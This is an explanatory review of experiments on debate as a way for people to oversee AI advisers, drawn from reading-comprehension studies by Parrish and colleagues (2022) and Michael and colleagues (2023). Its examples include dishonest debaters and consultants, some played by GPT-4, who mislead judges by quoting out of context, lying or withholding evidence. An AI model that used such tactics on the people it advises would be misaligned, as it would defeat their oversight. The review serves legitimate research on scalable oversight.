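About half of the questions are in the first row. In every row, snippets raised accuracy by 3.8 to 9.8 points, and arguments then lowered it by 1.6 to 4.6 points.

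In the first column, where judges had only the passage, the options that had fooled only hurried readers were the easiest to reject. The researchers had expected them to be the hardest, because judging with the passage alone is almost the same task as the QuALITY speed test. Judges in the new experiment had twice as long and only two options instead of four, but Parrish and colleagues said these differences did not fully explain the reversal.

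Snippets could help because a judge with only the passage has to guess which words to search for. Clicking a snippet takes the judge to a relevant paragraph, where the surrounding lines may show that a quotation is out of context.

In a more recent experiment on a different task, people also made better use of the evidence itself than of someone else's interpretation of it. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people an AI assistant to help them check facts in the output of AI systems. People relied on the assistant too much when they saw its explanation, confidence and verdict, but trusted it more appropriately when they saw only search results and evidence. The parallel is loose, because this assistant had no assigned side to defend.

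### Whether the judges had enough time

Ninety seconds may have been too short to weigh two arguments. If writers used their full allowance, the two arguments came to about 170 words. The snippets, nearly five per question on average, could add another 200. At a typical reading speed of 250 words a minute, reading all this would take about 90 seconds and leave no time for the passage.

Yet most judges answered before the timer ran out. The median time was 69 seconds with the passage alone, 54 with snippets, and 57 with snippets and arguments. The arguments gave judges up to 170 more words to read, but the median rose by only three seconds. Judges must have skimmed the arguments, or read them and spent less time on the snippets and the passage. In the second case, the arguments may have failed to help partly because they took time away from more useful text. The timings fit this explanation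 but cannot confirm it.

Parrish and colleagues had also tried different time limits on a separate, smaller group of judges while the writers were still at work. They began with 60 seconds. Several judges said this was too short to read the arguments, so in the second round the researchers allowed 90 seconds for half the questions. In the third round they allowed 120 seconds for half and 90 for the rest.

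Accuracy in the pilots barely changed with the time limit, though the researchers described the results in two slightly different ways. In their discussion, they reported virtually no difference between 60 and 120 seconds, with judges slightly less accurate at 120 than at 90. In an appendix, they described a small increase with longer limits, clearest for judges who had only the passage. On either description, extra time did not make the arguments useful.

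These pilots compare only one short limit with another. Parrish and colleagues acknowledged that 120 seconds might still be too short, and that judges might have rushed just as much as they did with 60 seconds. A judge may need several scenes from different parts of the story to check a claim such as "Si doesn't care for symbols of prestige", and two minutes is not long enough to find and read them.

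In the main experiment, workers who spent longer on each task were no more accurate on average than those who spent less. This is weak evidence about time limits, because slow and fast workers differ in other ways. A slow reader who needs 80 seconds may do no better than a fast reader who needs 50, and both might improve with five minutes.

### Practice

Practice does not seem to have taught judges to use the arguments better. Among workers who did at least 50 tasks in a condition, accuracy rose by about four percentage points between the first ten tasks and the last ten, and the rise was similar in all three conditions. The workers were probably just getting used to the task, because accuracy should have risen faster in the condition with arguments if they had been learning to tell honest arguments from misleading ones.

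Workers who did well with the passage alone also tended to do well when they had everything, including the two arguments (the correlation was 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match). Parrish and colleagues thought this was because some workers were better at choosing search terms. If so, that skill still mattered when workers had the arguments, which suggests that many kept searching the passage themselves.

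### Mistrust, and the pull of longer arguments

After the experiment, the researchers paid workers to answer a survey about their strategies. Of the 102 workers who had done at least ten tasks in every condition, 91 replied. Fifty-one said they had used the arguments. Another 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them partway through because they were too misleading. The researchers could not classify the other 19 answers.

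Mistrust does not seem to be the main reason for the null result. If the arguments had helped the people who read them, and the sceptics had only lowered the average, the readers should have been more accurate than the sceptics. Parrish and colleagues found no significant difference, though with only 21 sceptics they could have missed a small one.

By contrast, workers who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate in both conditions that offered them. This could partly be because conscientious people read more and also answer better. But the same workers also did better with snippets than without, which suggests that the snippets themselves helped.

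Parrish and colleagues considered it logical, and perhaps desirable, for judges to mistrust what they read, since half of the arguments defended a wrong answer. But they had not intended judges to ignore the arguments altogether, because a judge who does so also misses anything useful in the honest ones. They wondered whether deliberately showing people misleading arguments might be the wrong approach. They replied that AI systems already give false explanations, which may do more harm when users haven't been warned that an explanation could be wrong.

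Features unrelated to truth also swayed the judges a little. For every ten extra words in an argument, the chance that a judge would choose its option rose by about 1.2 percentage points. Each extra snippet added 4.2 points when judges could see the arguments and 2.8 when they could not. The researchers compared these choices with how often judges chose the same option when they saw only the passage, so the effects are not simply a result of writers finding more to say for the more plausible answer.

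Arguments for correct and incorrect answers did not differ significantly in length, so the judges' preference for longer arguments gave neither side an overall advantage. But some decisions still depended on word count, which is not evidence for either answer. A system trained to win debates would probably learn to write up to the length limit every time.

Parrish and colleagues looked for words typical of correct or persuasive arguments and found no clear pattern. The most common words in the correct arguments came from the same short list (earth, time, people, ship and planet) whether none of the judges had chosen the argument or all three had. Vocabulary therefore did not reveal which writers were dishonest, which met one of Irving and Askell's requirements for a debate task.

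Poor writing is unlikely to explain why the arguments did not improve accuracy. For their follow-up study later in 2022, Parrish and colleagues reread the arguments for four randomly chosen passages and scored them out of ten, where ten meant that the rater could not think of a better case for that answer. Two members of the team rated each question. Arguments for correct answers averaged 7.5 and arguments for incorrect ones 7.2, though these scores are the researchers' opinions of work they had commissioned.

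The same rereading suggested a different problem. Some questions, such as one about the mood of a story, have two defensible answers, one of which is merely better or more complete. The question about Si Pond's humility seems to be one of these. On such questions, neither writer has to lie or take facts out of context, as a writer defending a plainly false answer would, so both arguments can sound about equally convincing. A judge who reads a good case for each answer may be no closer to knowing which one the question writer had in mind.

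### How to read the null result

A null result can mean that there was no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. This experiment was fairly large. The published dataset contains 2,944 arguments, two for each of 1,472 questions, and with three judges per question there were about 4,400 judgements in each condition. If these were all independent, chance alone would produce a difference of more than two percentage points between two conditions only about one time in twenty.

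On that rough calculation, a benefit from arguments as large as the benefit from snippets would very probably have shown up. Judges also had plenty of room to improve. In the sample that Pang and colleagues checked, the majority answer from readers with unlimited time was right on 93.5% of questions, about 20 points higher than judges scored here with snippets.

The arguments may have slightly reduced accuracy. About half of the questions fall in the first row of the table, so the published percentages imply that overall accuracy was roughly two to three points higher with snippets alone than with snippets and arguments. Parrish and colleagues reported no clear effect of the arguments and published no significance test for the comparison. The two-point margin is approximate, because the same worker made many judgements and several judgements concerned the same question. The data are good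 evidence against a large benefit, but they don't show whether the arguments slightly reduced accuracy or had no effect.

The result also depends on the choice of baseline. Judges who had both snippets and arguments did better than judges with the passage alone in every row of the table, by between 1.0 and 5.2 points. But they would have done at least as well with the snippets and no arguments, so there is little reason to credit the arguments for the gain.

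These results come from judges who could look at the passage themselves. Michael and colleagues later suggested that this may have given the judges little reason to attend to the arguments. The results also cover only one kind of question about one kind of text. Parrish and colleagues described their study as limited in scope and "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of a debate format. They still thought explanations would probably help people with some tasks under some conditions.

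The researchers' main suggested explanation for the lack of gain was that the two arguments were written independently. A writer defending the wrong answer could quote a line out of context, and the other writer could not respond by quoting the sentence that followed.

Because the debaters wrote their single round of arguments simultaneously, neither could answer the other, so the judge also learned nothing from a claim going unchallenged. In OpenAI's game with the hidden photograph, by contrast, a debater who left a claim about a colour unchallenged was conceding it.

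This explanation is reasonable, but later evidence suggests that a second round does not always matter. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* compared its usual two-turn debates with single-turn debates by an AI model trained for that format. Judges were equally accurate in both, even though they had less to read in the single-turn debates.

In April 2022 Parrish and colleagues left the question of rebuttal to future research. They now had nearly 3,000 arguments that other writers could try to answer.

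## Adding one round of counter-arguments, 2022: still no gain

In October 2022, Parrish and colleagues published a test of their explanation for the first null result, which was that the arguments had not helped because nobody answered them. They hired ten new writers to rebut the existing arguments and showed judges the rebuttals too, but accuracy did not improve.

The stories, questions, opening arguments and snippets came from the April study, but the judges were new, had more time and could abstain. Comparing accuracy between the two studies is therefore risky, though each has its own baseline.

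### Rebuttals to arguments already written

For each question, a writer saw both options and both opening arguments, then rebutted one of the arguments. The rebuttal could cite new snippets from the story. Writers were instructed to respond to the argument rather than simply make a new case for the other option.

Writers again earned a larger bonus for persuading a judge of a wrong answer than of a right one. Those defending a wrong answer also got the bonus if the judge abstained, so they could earn as much by confusing a judge as by persuading one.

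One published example concerns a story in which an alien ship carries off a man named Kane and several others. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct option is delivering the passengers unharmed to its master, while the incorrect one has them going unharmed to bounty hunters pursuing them. In April, the writer defending the incorrect option had argued that the ship's masters were probably bounty hunters, because they wanted their captives undamaged.

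In the rebuttal to this argument, the opposing debater pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters and quoted the ship's assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". The quotation gave the judge a fact that was missing from the misleading argument, which is what a rebuttal is supposed to do.

The writer who rebutted the honest argument called it deceptive for ignoring the masters' ill intent, and cited two fragments, one of which compares the passengers to rabbits in a snare. These fragments show that the ship is a trap, but not who set it. An honest debater could have pointed this out in a third round, but the protocol ended after two. The honest writer had already said in April that the story never mentions bounty hunters, which a judge with the text open could check. On this question, the honest rebuttal may therefore have added little to what a careful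 judge already knew.

### How the pilot set the time limit

The judges in the April study had 90 seconds, which may have been too little time to read and check two arguments. This time, Parrish and colleagues measured how long people needed and then set a limit.

They ran a pilot with 32 freelance judges, who answered each question three times. At first the judges saw only the snippets, or the snippets and opening arguments, with no passage and no time limit. They then saw the second round of material and answered again. Finally they could open the passage for up to five minutes and give a last answer. Parrish and colleagues kept the 16 judges who did best on the last answer, and used those judges' response times to set the limit for the main experiment:

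| Stage of the pilot | A quarter answered within | Half answered within | Three quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening material | 49 seconds | 73 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Second-round material | 35 seconds | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| Passage | 54 seconds | 117 seconds | 195 seconds |

To give judges enough time even on longer or harder questions, the researchers limited each judgment to five minutes, slightly more than the 101 seconds for the opening material plus the 195 seconds for the passage. In the main experiment, judges gave two judgments per question with the passage available, so they could spend up to ten minutes on a question, about half the time it takes to read the whole story. Only the first of the two 2022 studies gave judges 90 seconds, although Michael and colleagues later described both that way.

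The longer limit removed one objection to the April study but made the expertise gap smaller. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues also gave people five minutes per QuALITY question. One of their five participants answered 89% correctly without help, against 49% for the other four. The researchers left that person out of the results because the experiment needed people who could not do the task alone. Parrish and colleagues selected the judges who were most accurate after seeing the passage, which favours people who are good at finding answers for themselves and so have less need of a debate.

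The pilot also included a stricter test than the main experiment. Its first two judgments came from people who could not see the passage, a setup similar to the one Michael and colleagues used the following year. Parrish and colleagues published the response times for these judgments but not their accuracy.

### Accuracy before and after the rebuttals

The main experiment tested whether written arguments helped judges, all of whom had the passage and the snippets. Judges answered on a seven-point slider that ran from complete confidence in one option to complete confidence in the other, with abstention in the middle. They answered once after the opening round and again after the rebuttal round. In the baseline, the rebuttal round supplied only new snippets.

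Partway through, the researchers changed the bonuses to make abstaining more attractive. The table gives the results under both sets of bonuses, counting any movement of the slider towards an option as choosing it. The last column leaves out abstentions and is calculated from the published figures.

| Bonuses | Judgment | Arguments shown? | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
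| Simple | First | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% | 81% |
| Simple | First | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% | 78% |
| Simple | Second | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Simple | Second | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Favouring abstention | First | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% | 82% |
| Favouring abstention | First | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% | 82% |
| Favouring abstention | Second | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
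| Favouring abstention | Second | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Judges who read arguments chose the correct option less often than judges who did not in all four comparisons, by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. Some of that difference comes from abstentions. If each abstention counts as half a correct answer, the average result of a coin flip, judges who read arguments still score roughly one to three points lower.

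The change in accuracy between judges' first and second judgments can be used to isolate the effect of the rebuttals. Under the simple bonuses, the share of correct answers did not change in the baseline and fell by 0.6 points among judges who read the arguments and rebuttals. Under the bonuses favouring abstention, it rose by 3.4 points in the baseline and by 4.1 points with arguments and rebuttals. Relative to the baseline, the rebuttals therefore lowered accuracy by 0.6 points under the simple bonuses and raised it by 0.7 points under the others. If the lack of rebuttals had been the main reason for the April result, accuracy should have clearly risen relative to the baseline in both cases.

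### How few judges the test had

Parrish and colleagues analysed these results with a repeated-measures analysis of variance, which compares each judge's accuracy across conditions. The eight conditions combined three factors: whether the judge saw arguments, whether the judgment was the first or second, and which of the two sets of bonuses applied. With abstentions left out, no factor or combination of factors had a significant effect on accuracy.

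When the researchers analysed the full seven-point scale, the only significant effect they found was that of the bonuses (F(1,12) = 13.2, p < 0.01). The 12 is a count of degrees of freedom, which equals the number of judges minus one if every judge contributes to every condition. The analysis therefore seems to rest on 13 people, compared with 194 judges in the April study.

Each of the 13 judges answered many questions, so the study could still provide a lot of data. But a few judges with unusual habits can move the average, and asking each judge more questions doesn't fix that. Parrish and colleagues did not publish how much the effect of arguments varied between judges. If the standard deviation was eight points, an observed loss of two points would be compatible with anything from a real loss of about seven points to a real gain of about three. The study is reasonable evidence that arguments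 and rebuttals did not help these judges much, but it can't rule out a small benefit or establish that the arguments did harm.

### When it pays to abstain

A judge who supervises an AI system can sometimes abstain, so a debate that leaves some questions open may still be useful if the judge is rarely wrong on the rest. Parrish and colleagues therefore set the bonuses so that judges would answer only when they were sure enough.

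The thresholds follow from the bonuses that Parrish and colleagues published. Suppose Cora, the judge from the earlier example, is deciding whether to move the slider one notch towards answer B. Under the simple scheme, she earns 30 cents if B is correct and loses 5 cents if it is wrong, while abstaining earns 15 cents. If p is the probability that B is correct, moving the slider earns her an average of 30p − 5(1 − p), or 35p − 5 cents. This is more than she earns by abstaining when p is above 20/35, or about 57%.

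Under the second scheme, the same move earns 35 cents if B is correct and loses 17 cents if B is wrong, while abstaining earns 20 cents. If p is the probability that B is correct, moving the slider earns her 52p − 17 cents on average, so she should move it only when p is above 37/52, or about 71%.

Parrish and colleagues round these thresholds up to 60% and 75%. They calculated expected earnings in steps of five percentage points and reported the first step at which answering paid more than abstaining.

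By the same arithmetic, moving the slider all the way pays best once a judge is about 67% sure under the simple scheme, and about 81% sure under the second. A judge who understood the simple bonuses would therefore have chosen the extreme position whether they were two-thirds sure or nearly certain. Parrish and colleagues found that, under these bonuses, judges who read the arguments were more often "confidently wrong" than judges who did not, but some of those answers may have come from people who were only two-thirds sure.

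But judges did not always respond to the money, and they showed more confidence than the researchers expected. In a survey after the pilot, several said they avoided abstaining because they disliked looking indecisive, or because they thought their job was to pick whichever answer sounded more correct. When the researchers changed the bonuses, they also told judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task and that they would not lose work for abstaining often.

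Abstentions then rose sharply, and the gap in errors between the two conditions disappeared. Judges who read the arguments were wrong about three percentage points more often than those who did not under simple bonuses, but slightly less often under the second scheme. Parrish and colleagues suggested that arguments may do harm when stakes are low and have no effect when they are higher.

One possible explanation is that the arguments had led judges to answer some questions when they were only guessing, and the new bonuses discouraged this. In the table, the change of bonuses lowered the share of correct answers at the second judgment by 7.5 points among judges with arguments, and the share of wrong answers by 7.4. The answers these judges stopped giving would therefore have been right about half the time. The answers that judges in the baseline stopped giving would have been right about two-thirds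 of the time.

This result is tentative. The interaction between arguments and bonuses was not statistically reliable. The two schemes also ran one after the other, so judges had more practice and new instructions under the second. Assigning the schemes at random would have made a stronger test.

### The quality of the rebuttals

Weak or irrelevant rebuttals could also have produced a null result. Writers' bonuses depended only on which option the judge chose, so writers had some reason to ignore their instructions. A writer might have earned more by making a better independent case than by answering the opponent.

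The researchers therefore also checked the rebuttals when they reread the arguments about four stories. They found that 90% of the rebuttals for correct answers and 85% of those for incorrect answers clearly responded to the argument they were supposed to answer. Two people scored each rebuttal out of ten, on the same scale as the opening arguments. Rebuttals averaged 7.9 for correct answers and 7.1 for incorrect answers, a gap of 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for the opening arguments.

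This is a small sign that a second round favours honesty, as the theory of debate predicts. But the raters had read the whole story, so they knew the material far better than the judges did. The scores also measured whether a rater could think of a better argument, not whether the argument would persuade someone. When a rebuttal supported an incorrect answer, the raters' two scores for it differed by 1.8 points on average, so the gap of 0.8 is not large.

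The researchers also studied the writers' tactics on five questions from each of the four stories. On factual questions, where one option was plainly false, writers defending the right option pointed to the relevant lines in the story, while their opponents took facts out of context or lied. The researchers thought the dishonest writers were at a strong disadvantage on these questions.

The two sides looked much more evenly matched on interpretive questions, which have two defensible answers. A reader may be confident that a story is melancholy without being able to quote a sentence that shows it. A rebuttal can expose a false claim about a crate of power cells, but it is less useful when both writers describe the same scene accurately and disagree about its tone.

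Parrish and colleagues suspected that interpretive questions made this task especially difficult for debate. They did not publish the proportion of such questions or the judges' accuracy on each kind. If half of the questions were interpretive, and rebuttals raised accuracy by six points on factual questions alone, the overall gain would be three points, which an experiment with thirteen judges could easily have failed to detect.

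### Whether debate is unhelpful for reading comprehension

Parrish and colleagues concluded that "debate is not a helpful format" for answering reading-comprehension questions, but added that it might still help on other tasks, such as highly technical ones. Their data support the narrower conclusion that one written argument and one written rebuttal on each side did not measurably help selected judges who could already see the passage and well-chosen snippets.

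The design tested whether rebuttals inform the judge, but not whether expecting one discourages debaters from making weak claims. The April writers had produced their arguments for a one-round experiment, so they had no reason to expect a rebuttal. The new writers, who wrote the rebuttals, didn't have to worry about a reply either. Michael and colleagues later argued that debaters have more reason to avoid lies when another round is always possible.

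The shortness of the debates does not fully explain the null result either. In AI debates about programming problems and logic puzzles, Elasky and colleagues found that a single criticism of a proposed answer could account for the whole gain from debate. Where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who also saw the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. However, the opening statements already criticised the other side's answer, so this protocol was closer to one argument and one rebuttal than to the April study. Elasky and colleagues found gains only when judges checked the criticism themselves rather than just summarising it. Parrish and colleagues did not measure how often their judges checked a rebuttal against the story.

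Short debates with a fixed number of rounds can help people too, at least against an easier baseline. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two AI debaters make three statements each, of up to 100 words, about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. By design, about half of the judges started with a true general belief about the topic and about half with a false one. The gain includes everything the judges learned from the debate, even facts they could have read without any argument, whereas Parrish and colleagues had already given their baseline judges the evidence.

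The choice of baseline also explains how other forms of help could work on QuALITY in the same year. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, people with a five-minute limit did much better when they could chat with an unreliable AI assistant than when they worked alone, and about ten points better than the assistant by itself. The people working alone had to find the relevant part of the story without help. Parrish and colleagues' judges had snippets in every condition, so the experiment could not measure whether debate helped them find the relevant text.

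In autumn 2022, members of the same New York University group began pilots for an experiment in which judges could not open the story. This restriction was needed to test whether people can learn the truth from a debate when they can't look it up.

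## Open-length debates led by the judge, 2023: a gain over a single adviser

Michael and colleagues ran this experiment between February and August 2023. The judge never saw the story, could question both debaters after every round, and decided when to stop. Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of these debates, compared with 74% when they questioned a single adviser.

The questions came from QuALITY-HARD. The researchers kept only those that every untimed reader had answered correctly and that those readers thought required more than a sentence or two of the story to answer. The second requirement was meant to remove questions that a single quotation could settle. Each debate offered the correct option and the wrong option that untimed readers had most often called tempting.

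### How a debate ran

The judge began by reading the question and the two answers, then stated a probability for each answer and could add initial thoughts. Both debaters then wrote their opening statements at the same time, so neither could frame the dispute first. The dishonest debater therefore had to invent a convincing account without knowing what the honest one would say.

After the openings, the judge commented and asked questions, then debater A replied, then debater B. Each debater could therefore respond to the other's latest point, and the judge could follow one thread of argument. Debater B replied last in every round, but a random draw decided which debater defended the correct answer. The judge saw neither reply until both were ready, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed who they were.

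A statement could be up to 750 characters (about 125 words), including up to 250 characters of quotations from the story. The website highlighted verified quotations in yellow, so the judge could tell them apart from a debater's paraphrase. A panel beside the debate listed the quotations in the order they appeared in the story. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, so two debaters could together quote at most about 1.8% of an average story in each round.

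The judge updated the probabilities on every turn. The debaters could see them, so they knew who was ahead and could work out what still bothered the judge.

The OpenAI team had told judges that a debater caught lying should lose. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because an honest debater might misread the story and say something false. They asked judges only to estimate which answer the question writer had marked as correct. Judges still usually turned against a debater whose lie was obvious.

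One published debate is about why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the spy story "The Cool War", sells small arms to two Cubans. The correct answer is that he wants a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wants the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

The dishonest debater had a strong quotation from the sale, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater quoted a later scene, in which the Cubans are under arrest and complain that "a fat little Russian" has framed them. After these openings, the judge was 70% sure of the wrong answer and asked the honest debater to show that the Russian was Pashkov.

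The honest debater quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat. The judge moved to 60% for the correct answer and asked how the frame-up had worked. The honest debater then quoted text showing that Pashkov had left an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The dishonest debater did not dispute this. The judge ended the debate after three rounds, 99% sure of the correct answer. The same judge would have chosen the wrong answer if the debate had ended after one round.

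### When another round is worth its penalty

The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Without the penalty for continuing, a judge who gave the correct answer a probability of 100% would score 0, while 50% would score −1, 10% would score −3.3, and 1% would score −6.6.

This formula rewards judges for stating what they believe. Suppose that Cora, judging the debate about Mara and the beacon, is 70% sure of answer B. If she reports 70%, her average score is 0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3), or −0.88. If she exaggerates and reports 90%, her average falls to −1.10, which is worse than if she had reported 50%.

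She can use the same arithmetic to decide when to stop. Suppose she expects the next round, in which Ben has to explain the full crate of power cells, to move her either up to 90% or down to 50%, with equal chances. Her average score would be −0.47 at 90% and −1 at 50%, or −0.73 overall. The penalty for continuing lowers this to −0.78. That is still better than the −0.88 she would average by stopping now, so she should ask for another round.

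If she expects the round to move her confidence only to 75% or 65%, her average score becomes −0.87 before the penalty and −0.92 after it, so she should stop. A round offsets its penalty if it is likely to move her confidence from 70% by about 12 points in either direction.

Small changes in confidence matter more when a judge is nearly certain. Michael and colleagues chose 0.05 so that a judge who is 90% sure still gains from another round that raises their confidence to only 92%.

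Each debater's score was log₂ of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. This gave even a losing debater a reason to keep trying, since moving the judge from 1% to 5% improves the score by more than two points. The researchers did not penalize debaters for length, because a penalty might have led those who expected to lose to argue badly on purpose to finish sooner. The researchers ranked participants on three leaderboards, for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters. Judges earned the same hourly pay regardless of their scores.

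### Consultancy, the single-adviser baseline

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in this study. The judge saw both answers and knew which one the consultant was defending, but not whether it was correct. The judge could stop at any point, as in a debate, and the same formula set the score.

The consultant could write 1,500 characters per round, including 500 characters of quotations. The two debaters shared the same allowance, so debate could not outperform consultancy just by giving the judge more text per round.

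The researchers designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training AI assistants on people's ratings. RLHF may produce misleading answers by accident, whereas consultancy requires the adviser to defend a wrong answer half of the time. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the study's lead author, Michael (2024), described consultancy as a "stand in for RLHF".

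The consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so judges started with the same odds in consultancy as in debate, but a real assistant may be right much more often. A judge who always believed an assistant that was right 90% of the time would also be right 90% of the time. The 74% accuracy in consultancy therefore measures how well people do when they question an adviser who lies half the time, and doesn't predict how accurate they are with an ordinary AI assistant.

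Leaving out evidence worked better for a dishonest consultant than refusing to answer, which would have looked suspicious. In a consultancy on the same question about Pashkov, the consultant defended the wrong answer with the quotation about a disturbance near the United States. When the judge asked what evidence an opposing debater would use, the consultant admitted that the Cubans were later arrested with weapons, but did not mention their complaint about the Russian or the invoice in the stolen car.

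The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which did not help. After eleven rounds, the judge settled on the wrong answer with 60% confidence, while suspecting the consultant was hiding something. The ten decisions to continue carried a total penalty of half a point.

A judge could reach the correct answer by persistently questioning a consultant who argued for the wrong one. The story "Muck Man" is about changelings, people whose bodies doctors have adapted for life on other planets. One judge had to decide what the main benefit of becoming a changeling was. The consultant argued for "superhuman powers", but the correct answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences. The judge noticed that a quotation about the advantages of changeling bodies broke off early, and asked for the text that followed. The consultant supplied it but left out some words in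 the middle. When the judge insisted on seeing them, they turned out to be "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling". The judge stopped after nine rounds, 90% sure of the correct answer.

Michael and colleagues said that this success was not typical of consultancies. They picked each of these transcripts to illustrate a point, so the transcripts don't show how often such things happened.

Judges and consultants both became better at consultancy with practice. In group feedback sessions, judges advised one another to describe a version of the story in which the answer the consultant opposed was right, and to make the consultant disprove it. This could push a dishonest consultant into a contradiction. Dishonest consultants learned to say that the story contained no evidence for the other answer, or to seem as helpful as possible.

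### Accuracy, length and confidence

The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest language model, in place of the human debaters and consultants. People judged in all four conditions:

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Quoted characters per round (limit 500) | Average judge score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
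| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04). If the two formats were equal, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time.

The percentages correspond to 130 correct judgments out of 154 with debate and 71 out of 96 with a single adviser. Applying the standard formula for comparing two proportions to these counts gives an approximate 95% interval for the true difference of about 0 to 21 percentage points, though this calculation is not the researchers' own. The data are therefore compatible with almost no gain and with a gain twice as large as the one observed.

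Judges could not be expected to reach perfect accuracy because some questions were faulty or debatable. After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. Michael and colleagues estimated from these ratings that even an expert would match the official answers only about 92.5% of the time. By that estimate, debate closed slightly more than half the gap between consultancy's accuracy and the highest achievable accuracy.

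The difference in length is much better established than the difference in accuracy. Debates took 2.7 rounds on average and consultancies took 4.0 (p < 0.0001). Judges were right more often in debates even though they saw less of the story, an average of 3.5% against 5.8% in consultancies.

Michael and colleagues suggested that an opponent makes a debater's claims more useful. If a debater says that Pashkov framed the Cubans and the opponent does not deny it, the judge has some reason to believe it even without a quotation. No one challenges a consultant's claims, true or false, so the judge has to ask for more evidence.

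Judges' probabilities were also more reliable in debates. Calibration error measures the average gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right, after grouping their answers by confidence. It was 0.11 for human debates and 0.17 for human consultancies. Judges were still overconfident when they were at least 95% sure after a human debate, as they were right 88% of the time.

The average scores are less encouraging than the accuracy figures. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1. Judges of human consultancies averaged −1.24, so by this measure they would have done better to ask nothing. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, only slightly better than not asking. The formula subtracts points for every extra round and many points for confident mistakes. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence loses more points than six answers of 50% combined.

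### Honest and dishonest consultants

Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. If about half of the 96 consultants were dishonest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. Judges would then have sided with the consultant in about 64% of all consultancies, even though the consultant was right in only about half of them.

AI judges can be more trusting than this. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time before the researchers trained it as a judge. Trusting judges are less accurate in consultancy, which makes debate look better by comparison.

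Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer than when it defended the correct one, the opposite of the pattern with human consultants. They were right 87% of the time in the first case and 74% in the second. GPT-4 lied badly, and judges learned to expose it. Some asked it to summarize the whole story, and its summary would sometimes give away the correct answer. When it was telling the truth, judges found no obvious lie but could not be sure there wasn't one.

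GPT-4 was a poor debater too. It quoted about a third as much of the story per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for the humans. In its debate about Pashkov, both sides kept returning to the line about a disturbance near the United States. The judge called the exchange circular and ended the debate with 65% confidence in the correct answer.

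Michael and colleagues saw a hopeful trend in these results. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled people raised accuracy in debates from 78% to 84% but lowered it in consultancies from 80% to 74%. If the trend continued, more capable AI systems would make debate more useful and single advisers more dangerous.

But neither change was statistically significant. Debate's lead over consultancy was about 12 points larger with people than with GPT-4, but a rough calculation from the published counts puts the margin of error on that difference at about 16 points. People also differed from GPT-4 in more than skill, since its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, which may have made it worse at lying than its general ability would suggest. The GPT-4 results are mainly of historical interest because they come from one early model with one set of instructions.

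### Why judges got answers wrong

The researchers read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge was wrong and labelled what had gone wrong. One session could have several problems. The published percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies, and the table converts the most important percentages back into counts.

| Problem | Consultancies (25 wrong) | Debates (24 wrong) |
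|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | 13 | – |
| Honest side did not present important evidence when needed | 5 | 11 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 5 | 9 |
| Dishonest side played on a mistaken intuition of the judge | 6 | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 2 | 6 |
| Debater did not respond to the opponent | 0 | 5 |
| Judge stopped immediately after switching answers | 1 | 2 |

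Judges stopped too soon in eight of the 24 debates. In one, the question was whether the character Robert still has feelings about killing Peter. The honest debater quoted a tear running down Robert's cheek, and the dishonest debater quoted Robert calling himself "a being of logic". After one round the judge chose the wrong answer with 70% confidence, remarking that a reply was unlikely. The honest debater therefore could not point out that Robert's description of himself might not be accurate.

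Michael and colleagues proposed requiring judges to continue for another round after the openings and after any change of mind, or rewarding accuracy more. The penalty for each extra round, 0.05, was small enough that judges should usually have continued, but it did not include the time and effort of judging another round.

The most common problem in debates was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In at least one case, the honest debater lied about the story. The opponent exposed the lie, and the judge ended the debate 99% sure of the wrong answer.

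The researchers argued that most of these mistakes would become rarer with more careful judges and better debaters. But they expected the main problem in consultancies to get worse, because a more capable adviser would be better at hiding evidence and might know far more than the contents of one short story.

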